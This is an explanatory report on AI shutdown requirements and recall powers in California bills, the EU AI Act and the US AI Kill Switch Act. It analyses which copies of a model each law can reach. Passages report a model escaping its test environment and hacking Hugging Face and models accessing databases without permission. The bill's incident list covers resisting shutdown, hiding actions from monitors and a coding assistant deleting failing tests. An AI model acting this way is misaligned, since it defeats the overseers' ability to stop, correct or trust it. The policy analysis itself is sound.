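# Shutdown requirements and recall powers in AI law

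## What the law can switch off, and by what means

A shutdown requirement obliges an AI developer to keep a working means of switching its model off. A recall power lets a public authority order a model, or a product that contains one, off the market. California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement in 2024 as part of SB 1047, but the governor vetoed the bill. The European Union's AI Act includes recall powers. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a July 2026 bill in the US House of Representatives, would add a federal power to order a shutdown.

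The danger behind these texts was still largely hypothetical in 2024, but that has changed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as its lead writer, cites models that have found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its testing environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* describes both the incident and the bill's introduction a few days later.

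### Models, weights and copies

An AI model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a program that calculates with them. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation, defined a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs turn into outputs. Running a trained model is called inference. A user sends in some text, computers process it using the weights, and the model returns an answer. Fine-tuning is a further, usually much smaller round of training on extra data, which adjusts the weights and so changes how the model behaves.

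A developer can shut down a model by cutting off its users or by stopping the computers that run it. Either way, the weights survive and the developer can start the model again. Deleting the weights would be far more drastic, but it would help little if somebody else has a copy.

Suppose a company trains a large language model and sells access to it through an online interface. A hospital pays for a version fine-tuned on its discharge letters and builds it into software that drafts medication instructions for patients going home. Months later, an employee copies the original model's weights, and they turn up on a file-sharing site.

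The original is a hosted model, which runs on computers that the company owns or rents, so the company can turn it off immediately. Whether the company can turn off the hospital's version depends on the contract. If that version runs on the company's machines, the company can turn it off too, but if the hospital took the weights and runs them on its own machines, the company can only ask the hospital to shut it down. The leaked copy is now in effect an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, copy and run, although nobody decided to publish it. A website can take the file down, but people who have already downloaded it will still have their copies.

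Lawyers call both of the later copies derivatives. SB 1047 counted even unmodified copies as derivatives, so the leaked file would have been one, as would the hospital's version. The bill's shutdown requirement covered only derivatives that the developer controlled.

An AI system is the whole product, including the model and the interface, filters, databases and other software around it. Drafters do not always distinguish the system from the model. California's SB 1047, which did not become law, included a definition of "artificial intelligence". A year later, SB 53, which did become law, used the same sentence to define "artificial intelligence model", and so describes a model as a kind of system (enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). In Europe, the distinction largely determines which authority is in charge. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance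 Authorities under the AI Act*, national market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, enforce the rules for AI systems. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, which can take on a wide range of tasks.

These laws still apply to developers that publish their models' weights. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which covers both paid interfaces and free downloads. The European Commission also treats a developer as the provider of a general-purpose model whether it charges for the model or gives it away. After publication, the developer keeps its legal duties but loses practical control over the copies, which causes much of the difficulty in this area of law.

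In America, coverage also depends on size. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including the developer's own later fine-tuning. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply where a company has computing power worth over $100 million and earns at least $500 million a year from AI. The hospital would almost certainly fall under neither. The EU AI Act instead bases its heaviest duties on what a system is for, such as hiring, policing or medical devices, and has separate rules for general-purpose models.

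### Four legal tools

SB 1047 would have required a developer to have a shutdown capability before it began training a model. This is an engineering duty, since in practice somebody at the company has to know where the running copies are and have a tested way of stopping them. The bill would have left the decision about when to shut down to the company in the first instance, and required it to describe the conditions for a shutdown in its own written safety protocol. The duty presupposes that the developer controls the computers running the model, so in the example the company could comply fully and the leaked copy would go on running.

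A public official decides whether to order a shutdown or recall after learning of a problem. Laws differ on how serious the problem must be. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to determine first that a listed type of incident had occurred. European authorities can act before any incident if a system poses a risk or merely breaks the rules. One such breach, under the European Commission's *Article 83*, is a missing or improper CE mark on a high-risk system. The mark is the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. If the provider does not correct the problem in the time allowed, the authority must restrict, prohibit, withdraw or recall the system. Withdrawal stops a product still in the supply chain, while recall retrieves or disables one that customers already have. For general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Article 93*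 allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A shutdown order works only if its recipient is within the authority's jurisdiction and able to comply. The German broadcaster DW objected that the American AI Kill Switch Act would still rely on the cooperation of profit-driven private companies. The objection is fair, though it applies to most regulation, and it is also a reason to combine a required shutdown switch with the power to order its use, as the bill does. A company can't carry out an order quickly if it has never built a switch, and if no authority can order the switch to be used, the decision is left to the people with the most to lose from a shutdown.

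Incident reporting matters to shutdown because an authority cannot act on an incident it has not heard about, but a report does not stop a model by itself. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The Office must review the report and may pass it to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the law gives it no power to switch the model off.

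A developer can report an event only if it notices it, and must do so only if the event fits the legal definition. Both conditions can fail in the example. The hospital's staff would see a wrong dose long before the company did, but SB 53 puts the duty to report on the company alone (the staff may use a channel open to any member of the public). SB 53 also counts the theft of weights by itself as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. SB 1047 would have required a report of the leak sooner, because it made theft or escape of the weights reportable once it demonstrably increased the risk of a grave harm, and gave the developer 72 hours to report it.

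The law can also set a condition of release, a requirement that a developer must meet before it may lawfully supply a model. SB 1047 had a strong one, a ban on making a model available if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. SB 53 instead requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or at deployment. A large developer must include a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, but no particular result bars release. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists this as one of the gaps in the state's law, which sets no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

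This tool matters most for open-weight models, because it applies while the developer can still withhold the weights. However, it works only if tests reveal a danger before the public has used the model, and if someone has already decided how much danger is too much. It also applies only when a developer seeks to release a model. The employee who leaked the weights in the example did not apply for anything, and the Hugging Face attack happened during an internal evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

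### Stopping a model and undoing what it has done

Shutting down a model prevents new errors but does not undo the effects of earlier ones. Suppose the hospital's software has printed a wrong dose in patients' letters for a month before the company switches the model off. No new letter will carry the error, but patients still have the old letters, and some may already have taken the wrong dose. Similarly, if a model sends messages or changes files on its own, a shutdown prevents its next action but does not reverse its earlier ones. Somebody has to trace the effects and repair them one at a time, by calling the patients or restoring the files from a backup, and some effects cannot be repaired. None of the four tools does this. A few provisions would make it easier, such as the AI Kill Switch Act's rule that a company under an order must preserve the model's weights and operating data and,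 as far as practicable, notify users. Even a European recall, which reaches products already in customers' hands, does not undo the effects those products have had.

Stopping a model can also disrupt the work of people who rely on it. If the nurses have come to depend on the software, a shutdown leaves them writing instructions by hand on a full ward. This is why SB 1047 directed developers to take account of possible disruption to critical infrastructure, and why the federal bill mentions moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model. A developer can, however, reverse the shutdown of a hosted model. In June 2026 US export controls led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for all users, and it redeployed them later that month, after the government lifted the controls. A release of weights can't be reliably reversed, because nobody can be sure of having collected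 every copy. So even a law that can stop a model may have no means of undoing what the model has already done or the release of its weights.

### Where the laws stand

Neither of the two bills above that would require a shutdown capability, SB 1047 and the AI Kill Switch Act, has become law. SB 1047 passed both chambers in California, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then convened a group of experts, whose report led to SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). An analysis for the California State Assembly calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". Ziosi interprets it as a law for gathering evidence to inform later policy, and reports that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. California may still revisit shutdown requirements. In November 2026 the state published recommendations, which are not law, for verified shutdown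 protocols and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

The AI Kill Switch Act was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. In September, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that Kennedy was preparing a separate shutdown bill and that senators of both parties expected no AI bill to advance.

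Under *Article 113, EU AI Act*, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, and the chapter with the withdrawal and recall powers is not among the listed exceptions. A week before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the delay affects only the chapter containing those duties. The authorities therefore already have the power to order withdrawals and recalls, but many of the rules whose breach would justify such an order start only in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. If the hospital's software counts as a medical device, the later date applies to it.

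| Law or bill | Tools it uses | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Shutdown capability; incident reports; condition of release | Passed in 2024, vetoed; defunct |
| SB 53 (California) | Incident reports; disclosure at release, with no safety standard to meet | Enacted on 29 September 2025; in force |
| EU AI Act | Withdrawal and recall; incident reports; conditions of release for high-risk systems | In force; recall powers apply since 2 August 2026, most high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
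| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Shutdown capability; shutdown order; incident reports | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026; not law |

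## California's full-shutdown requirement and the dispute over it

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Within days, a law firm's note to clients, Benesch's *California Senator Scott Wiener Introduced New Bill* (2024), said the bill would require a kill switch. The nickname stuck, although the bill's own term was "full shutdown". The heading of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) lists ten rounds of amendments between March and August, five in each chamber. The meaning of "full shutdown" changed a good deal over that time, and some of the best-known criticism of the clause fits the early wording much better than the final wording.

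### How the definition changed

In the early versions, a developer needed a shutdown capability only until it had shown that its model was safe. DLA Piper's *California's SB-1047* (2024), a summary of the February text, describes safety determinations that developers had to make before training. The California Legislature's text of 8 April called the necessary finding a "positive safety determination". To make one, a developer had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had, or came close to having, a hazardous capability. These capabilities included helping to create a weapon that causes mass casualties and doing at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer had to leave a safety margin and allow for changes that others might make after training. A danger that emerged only when outside experts fine-tuned the model still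 counted.

A developer could make the determination before training if the planned model would be no more capable than a model that already had one, or than a model below the bill's size threshold that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. Otherwise, it had to train and test the model first. Until it made the determination, the developer had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown".

The definition of full shutdown was much broader than this limited purpose needed. It meant ending the model's operation, "including all copies and derivative models", on all computers and storage devices in the custody, control or possession of "a person", which the bill defined as any individual, company or other nongovernmental group. Read literally, this meant a developer would have needed a way to stop copies on strangers' laptops. No developer can do that once anyone can download the weights and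 run them offline, so developers could lawfully have published the weights only of models with a positive determination. Getting one for an open-weight model near the frontier would have meant ruling out any dangerous capabilities that experts might bring out by fine-tuning.

The drafters may well have meant something narrower. On 5 June the California Legislature replaced "a person" with the developer of the original model or the operator of a computing cluster, a very large group of linked machines that can train AI models. The old phrase was probably a clumsy way of covering both. The same amendment excluded models obtained under a licence that was neither granted "on a discretionary basis" nor separately negotiated. Open-source licences fit this description because they offer everyone the same terms.

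Wiener had invited amendments in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, dated 20 May 2024. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that he promised to change the rules on both fine-tuning and shutdown to placate open-source developers. He later said that people had repeatedly raised the shutdown clause with him, and that the amended text made it clear that developers need not be able to shut down models no longer in their possession.

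Under the June exception, a company that sold access to a hosted model on standard terms might have argued that its ordinary customers also held a non-negotiated licence, and that a full shutdown therefore did not require cutting them off. The final text has no such exception and no list of machines. Whether a full shutdown includes a copy depends only on whether the developer controls it.

| | 8 April 2024 | 5 June 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
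|---|---|---|---|
| Which copies must stop | "all copies and derivative models" | The same | The model and all derivatives "controlled by a developer" |
| Whose machines | Those of "a person" | Those of the original developer or a cluster operator | Not specified; control decides |
| Rented machines | Included, if "remotely provided by agreement" | Included | Not mentioned |
| Exception | None | Models obtained under non-discretionary, non-negotiated licences | None |
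| Stopping training | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Included |
| When the duty ends | On a positive safety determination | On a "limited duty exemption" | No exemption for models found to be safe |

The clause became narrower in reach but stricter in timing. By June legislators had renamed the positive safety determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it easier to get, since a developer now had to give only "reasonable assurance" that the model was safe. The final text removed the exemption, so every covered model needed a shutdown capability, even if it looked harmless in tests. A covered model was one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million.

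The express mention of training was an improvement because a model can do damage before its release, as an OpenAI model did when it attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The final clause would have required a working shutdown switch from the start.

### What the final text required

The California Legislature's final text qualified several of the developer's duties, including the one on cybersecurity, with the word "reasonable", but not the duty to have a shutdown capability before training. It also left "promptly" undefined and required no shutdown drill. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, so a company that documented a shutdown capability it didn't have would at least have risked discovery.

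The developer's safety and security protocol had to describe "the conditions under which a developer would enact a full shutdown", whereas the April text had referred to conditions that would "require" one. The change matters less than it seems, because another provision required the developer to implement its protocol as written and to make senior staff responsible for doing so. For example, a company whose protocol promised a full shutdown if its model copied itself to an outside server would have broken the law by keeping the model running after that happened.

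The company chose those conditions itself, and the bill set no minimum. The main limit on this choice was that the company had to publish the protocol, with redactions for matters such as trade secrets and public safety. The Attorney General could ask for the full version.

The bill would have required the developer to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure only "as appropriate", and would not have prohibited a shutdown that caused disruption. The provision mentions the disruption that stopping "particular covered model derivatives" could cause, which suggests that a developer might treat some versions differently. Yet a full shutdown by definition stops every derivative that the developer controls. The bill did not make clear whether a developer could keep one version running for another day because an electricity company depended on it, while stopping the rest.

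The developer's duties also did not apply to a product or service to the extent that they strictly conflicted with the terms of a federal contract.

The Attorney General could sue to enforce the bill. A first violation could cost a developer up to 10 percent of the price of the computing power used to train the model, and later violations up to 30 percent. These penalties applied only where the violation caused death, bodily harm, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. A company that had merely failed to build a shutdown switch would have been more likely to face an injunction, a court order to comply. A judge could conceivably have ordered a shutdown through an injunction, but the bill gave no official the power to order one directly.

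Cloud companies also had a shutdown duty. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator of the computing cluster had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or operate models. The bill defined a cluster as having a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, 10²⁶ operations take a million seconds, or about twelve days, so the duty applied to very large installations and customers.

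Under the cluster duty, a cloud company would have had the technical means to stop a model on its rented machines if the developer could not or would not do so. However, the bill required only developers, not cloud companies, to state when they would use their shutdown powers. The fines were also small, at up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a $10 million limit on the total for related violations.

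### Four copies of one model

The company from the earlier example sells access to its model, and a hospital uses a fine-tuned version. Suppose the model is large enough to be a covered model, a thief steals a copy, and the company later publishes the weights. The final text treats the copies as follows.

| Copy | Who controls it | Must the developer be able to stop it? | What else in the bill bears on it |
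|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted original | The developer | Yes | Cluster duty, if it runs on a large rented cluster |
| Hospital's version, on the developer's machines | Most likely the developer | Yes | The developer's duty to prevent unsafe modifications |
| Hospital's version, on the hospital's machines | The hospital | No | Risk assessment before release |
| Openly downloaded copy | Whoever downloaded it | No | Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk |
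| Stolen copy | The thief | No | Cybersecurity duty; report within 72 hours |

The hospital's version is the hard case because the bill never defined control. If the hospital runs the version itself under a contract that lets the company end the licence, the company has a legal right to demand a shutdown but no technical means to carry it out. The April wording had expressly addressed rented machines, but the final wording would have left a court to decide whether a contractual right amounted to control. The court would probably have decided that it did not, because the clause required a capability to stop the model promptly.

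Read literally, the definition of a derivative covers a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would exclude nearly every customer's version. The drafters almost certainly did not intend that. The hospital's version would have qualified anyway, because the definition separately includes any copy combined with other software.

At the other extreme, a customer that spent more than $10 million fine-tuning the model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have created a new covered model. The customer would then have been that model's developer and would have needed its own way to shut it down. No hospital would fine-tune a model on this scale, but another AI company might.

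Once the weights were public, the company would still have had to be able to stop the copies on its own servers, but this achieves little if the same model is available elsewhere for free. It also achieves little against a stolen copy, whose holder is more likely to mean harm. The cluster duty might have applied to a public or stolen copy if somebody ran it on a large cluster and used as much computing power as it takes to train a covered model. But running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a careful thief could easily have stayed below that level.

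### The objections and the replies

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for the ImageNet collection of labelled images, attacked the clause in an essay in August 2024. She argued that the kill switch would severely damage open-source AI, because developers would hesitate to build on a program they had downloaded if they feared that somebody could delete it. This was a serious objection to the April wording, which covered all copies, even those on storage devices, where weights sit without running. But legislators had changed the wording in June, two months before the essay appeared. The June text, and even more clearly the final one, did not require developers to be able to shut down copies that strangers had downloaded.

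They did not settle the wider dispute over open-weight models. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which work on open-source software and AI, wrote to Wiener on 8 August that they supported responsible development but that the bill needed significant improvement to avoid harming the open-source community. In September the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, said the concerns it had raised in May remained.

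The final text partly supports them. The duties to shut down, secure and report incidents applied to derivatives only if the developer controlled them. The duty to take reasonable care against unreasonable risks and the ban on risky releases had no such limit, so a company that published weights would have had to consider in advance what strangers might make of them. According to Bloomberg Law, startups feared that companies such as Meta would close off their models to reduce their liability, leaving small firms that couldn't train models from scratch with nothing. This fear was reasonable, but it arose from the release rules, so deleting the shutdown clause would not have removed it.

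The fear was also mostly about the next generation of models. Meta's largest open-weight model that summer, Llama 3.1 405B, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, well under the bill's threshold.

A commercial version of Li's point about deletion is that customers will not build on a model that can vanish. This is a real risk for hosted models, but it does not depend on SB 1047. A company can already withdraw a hosted model whenever its contracts allow, and Anthropic's customers lost two models in June 2026 although no law required a shutdown capability. SB 1047 would at least have let customers read some of the conditions for a shutdown beforehand. But it did not entitle them to notice or a replacement, and its clause on critical infrastructure would not have helped an ordinary business whose software stopped working. The amendments did little to address this objection.

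Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain and Coursera, opposed the bill's whole design because he thought the law should regulate applications rather than the general-purpose technology. He compared AI models to electric motors, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. A motor's manufacturer can't make sure that nobody will ever use it to build a bomb. No amendment addressed this objection, because computing power and cost still determined which models the bill covered.

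Ng's argument is strong against making developers answer for every later use, but much weaker against a shutdown requirement. A manufacturer has no control over a motor after selling it, whereas the developer of a hosted model runs it every time somebody uses it. If the model itself is faulty, the developer can stop it for every customer at once, while a rule about applications would require each hospital, bank and school to notice the fault and act separately. The comparison with motors does hold for downloaded weights, but the final version of the shutdown requirement did not apply to them.

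The opposite complaint is that the clause missed the copies that matter most. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener on 2 August that the bill would not achieve its goals, which is partly true of shutdown. A responsible company would probably turn off a dangerous hosted model anyway. The greater danger comes from a stolen copy, or one that a model has sent to an outside server by itself, and the shutdown duty in the final text covered neither. The amendments that addressed the open-source objection made this gap explicit. It was hard to avoid, because the old wording required developers to control other people's copies, which none of them could do.

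A duty that covers only hosted models still has some use. In 2024 most people used the largest models through their developers' own services, and a company in a hurry may fail to build a reliable switch or may not know where all its internal copies are running. For copies outside the developer's control, the bill relied on other provisions, mainly the duty to protect the weights from theft. The fair criticism is that the term "full shutdown" suggested a broader duty than the definition imposed.

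The shutdown clause would have covered models hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither company's position on the bill depended on it, perhaps because both ran their models on computers they controlled and could already do most of what it required. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter of 21 August and argued for federal regulation instead. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise any of the bill's provisions, and that Congress had failed to act. Anthropic had asked in July for changes to enforcement, chiefly so that the state would not penalise developers before any harm had occurred. In August it told Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain of this.

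Wiener called the bill "light-touch" shortly before the Assembly vote (Fortune, 2024). The label is fair for the final shutdown clause, but less so for the bill as a whole.

### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. According to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*, his main reason was that the bill targeted all large models regardless of the risk they posed. He argued in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the largest ones could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk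 setting or made critical decisions.

Newsom's veto message did not discuss the shutdown requirement. Like Ng, he considered how people use a system, but he was addressing which models a law should cover. His reasoning would be consistent with a shutdown duty for a different set of models, including smaller ones. The veto is therefore very little evidence of whether he thought a required switch was a bad idea, and two years later he was promoting one.

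The expert group that Newsom convened after the veto, co-led by Li, published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. According to TechRepublic, the group agreed with Newsom that size alone was not enough to classify a model, and regarded third-party risk evaluations as key.

### What SB 53 left out

SB 53 has no shutdown requirement and no rules for computing clusters. It does require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a company must follow any shutdown procedure it describes there, but it may leave shutdown out of the framework and have no shutdown mechanism. SB 1047 would also have let companies choose their own conditions for a shutdown, but it would have required every covered developer to have a shutdown mechanism.

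According to the enacted text on LegiScan, SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally. The requirement might alert officials to a danger like the one that materialised in July 2026, but it gives neither them nor the company any additional means of stopping the model.

### The 2026 order and its recommendations

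Newsom returned to the issue of shutdown after a series of cyberattacks by AI agents. On 18 September 2026 he signed Executive Order N-9-26, which focused on two existing laws and called for experts to make further recommendations (Ruskin 2026, *Newsom Orders Formation of State AI Panel to Study 'Kill Switch' Options*). The order told state agencies to speed up implementation of SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. It also asked the experts to explore how companies and the state could ensure that a dangerous model could be shut down before it caused more harm.

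Five days later, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) named the panel's four members: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who works on AI alignment and regulation; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor and former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute. The proposals before them included requiring companies to develop an emergency shutoff and requiring frontier companies to let independent third parties work inside them and check their safety claims.

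The recommendations were due on 16 November and appeared on 18 November. They include the verified shutdown protocols and the emergency power described earlier. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), reprinted from the news site CalMatters, adds that the state's power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong, and that developers of large systems would have to show that they could shut them down.

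Both proposals go beyond SB 1047. That bill required companies to have a shutdown switch but not to show that it worked, and it let them decide whether to use it. The new proposals would require the switch to be tested and would let the state overrule a company that refused to use it. They would also cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, to help officials learn of an emergency in time.

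The value of a shutdown demonstration depends on who checks it. Rif Saurous of the nonprofit evaluator METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies so they can keep working with them. To address this, the panel says the state should license auditors and consider assigning them to companies itself. This seems well worth doing for shutdown tests, since a company could easily stage a successful test on a few servers while other copies of the model ran elsewhere.

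The recommendations are less clear about which copies a shutdown would have to reach. The announcement by the Governor of California refers to companies shutting down "their models" and does not mention copies that other people hold. Legislators spent the summer of 2024 on this problem, and a new bill that used the phrase without defining it would start the dispute again. In October 2026, Frazier (2026) complained in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers who wanted kill switches had left it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when their use would be justified. California's proposals specify fairly well who would use a kill switch, but they describe when its use would be justified only with the word "emergency".

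Another gap is what would happen if a company ignored the state's order. Officials might consider cutting off the electricity, but *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state authorities could lawfully do this quickly. They would first have to find the machines, and backup generators kept data centres running when the grid connection failed in two recent events. If a company does not act voluntarily, the realistic option is to go to court. Colgan and colleagues also criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. SB 1047 had nearly the opposite weakness. Its cluster duty would have given cloud companies a tested legal reason to build a second switch, but nobody in government could have told them to use it. CalMatters' list of the new recommendations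 includes no similar duty for cloud companies.

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with legislators to put "real shutdown authority into law". Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December 2026.

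## US proposals for government shutdown orders

On 23 July 2026, members of the US House of Representatives introduced two rival bills that would let a cabinet secretary order a company to stop an AI model. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which would give this power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would give it to the Secretary of Commerce. Obernolte and Lieu had co-led the House's AI task force in the previous Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026).

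The government had already forced two Anthropic models offline in June, but it had to use export law. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's objection that Washington has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent rules for when to use it. Both bills would set some rules. They differ most on what must go wrong before the government can order a shutdown and how soon a company can challenge the order.

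### Who would need a switch

The U.S. House of Representatives draft of the AI Kill Switch Act, dated 13 July, sets two financial tests. The computing used to develop a system must be worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar, and the company and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The company need not have developed the system, so a cloud company that ran another firm's model would qualify if it earned enough from that model.

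Because the revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, a start-up would not need a switch until the January after its launch at the earliest, even if its first product was extremely capable. An established company would probably need one for a new model immediately, because its older models earn enough and the duty applies to any "covered technology of such covered entity".

The Secretary could close this gap by updating the definitions of the companies and systems that the bill covers. The bill would require the Secretary, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), to update them by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary would have to consider the burden on small businesses and capabilities that matter to national security, such as hacking. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use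 would be exempt.

### The four capabilities and the graduated measures

A covered company would need the technical means to stop inference, to cut off all users, to suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, and to shut the system down. Stopping inference goes further than cutting off users, since a company can lock out its customers while its own staff keep running the model. The bill does not define shutting down. Unlike the final text of SB 1047, it does not expressly include stopping training.

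The power to suspend individual users is the most delicate. Either the company or the Secretary may identify a user as at risk of breaking any law or merely the terms of service. An emergency order may include any of the four actions, so after an incident the government could order a company to cut off a named customer. The bill lets the company challenge the order but gives the customer no such right.

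The bill weakens this duty by requiring no drills or routine inspections and by excusing a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. If a company never tests its shutdown switch and so never discovers that it is broken, the 30 days never begin. CISA would have to publish standards for shutting systems down, but companies would not have to follow them.

The bill also directs the Secretary to consider requiring a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". The phrase echoes the title of *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation. The report sets out four stages for developers to respond to dangers that emerge after release: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery. A follow-up paper, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI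 risks* (2024), explains that developers need several responses ready because tests before release may miss some risks, and later improvements or new uses may create others. A developer can restrict certain users, limit how often people use the model, remove a capability, forbid particular uses, shut the model down, or combine these measures.

The bill contains close equivalents of most of them. It mentions slowing inference, reducing the system's computing power and disabling a capability, and it adds moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. If the hospital's software from the earlier example made mistakes only about blood thinners, the company could block that subject or restore last month's version, and the nurses could keep using the rest.

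However, the Secretary would only have to consider such a framework, not adopt it. In the follow-up paper, graduated measures also depend on continuous logging and monitoring, because a company can't choose the right measure without knowing what the model is doing. The bill requires neither. It also has no equivalent of the recovery stage, which becomes a problem once an order is in force.

### What has to happen before an order

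The Secretary could issue an order only after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a covered incident "has occurred". The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
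- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second kind requires harm, so the past tense is less restrictive than it sounds. If a model hid its actions from a monitor, the Secretary could order a shutdown the next day, before anyone was hurt.

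The loss-of-control category may be too broad. The bill gives serious examples, such as a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without permission, but the category is not limited to them. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program arguably pursues a goal that nobody intended. If such cases count, companies would have to report many trivial events, each within 15 days, and any of them could justify an order. The main safeguard is that the action ordered must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

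The list is too narrow on misuse. Suppose researchers discover that customers can easily get a hosted model to help them make a biological weapon. If the model has not hidden anything or resisted anyone, and no one has died yet, the Secretary would probably have to wait, unless a court accepted that a model that obeys the wrong person is out of control. A human stealing a model's weights would not count either.

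This is odd because the bill's graduated measures are meant for cases with evidence of a "credible risk" of an incident. A company might need tools for acting on such a risk even though the government could not order it to use them. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a supporter of the bill, described it as broader than it is, saying it would empower the government to act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Credible risk would be a better trigger than the one in the bill's text.

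### The incidents behind the bill

According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), the bill addresses the problems behind the recent attack on Hugging Face and the Commerce Department's decision to restrict Anthropic's models because of their hacking abilities. The Secretary probably could not have issued an order in either case.

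The Hugging Face attack began in an internal evaluation, and the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The government could reasonably argue that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that this environment was no longer controlled once the model had broken out. OpenAI could reply that the bill doesn't require a controlled environment for "other structured testing".

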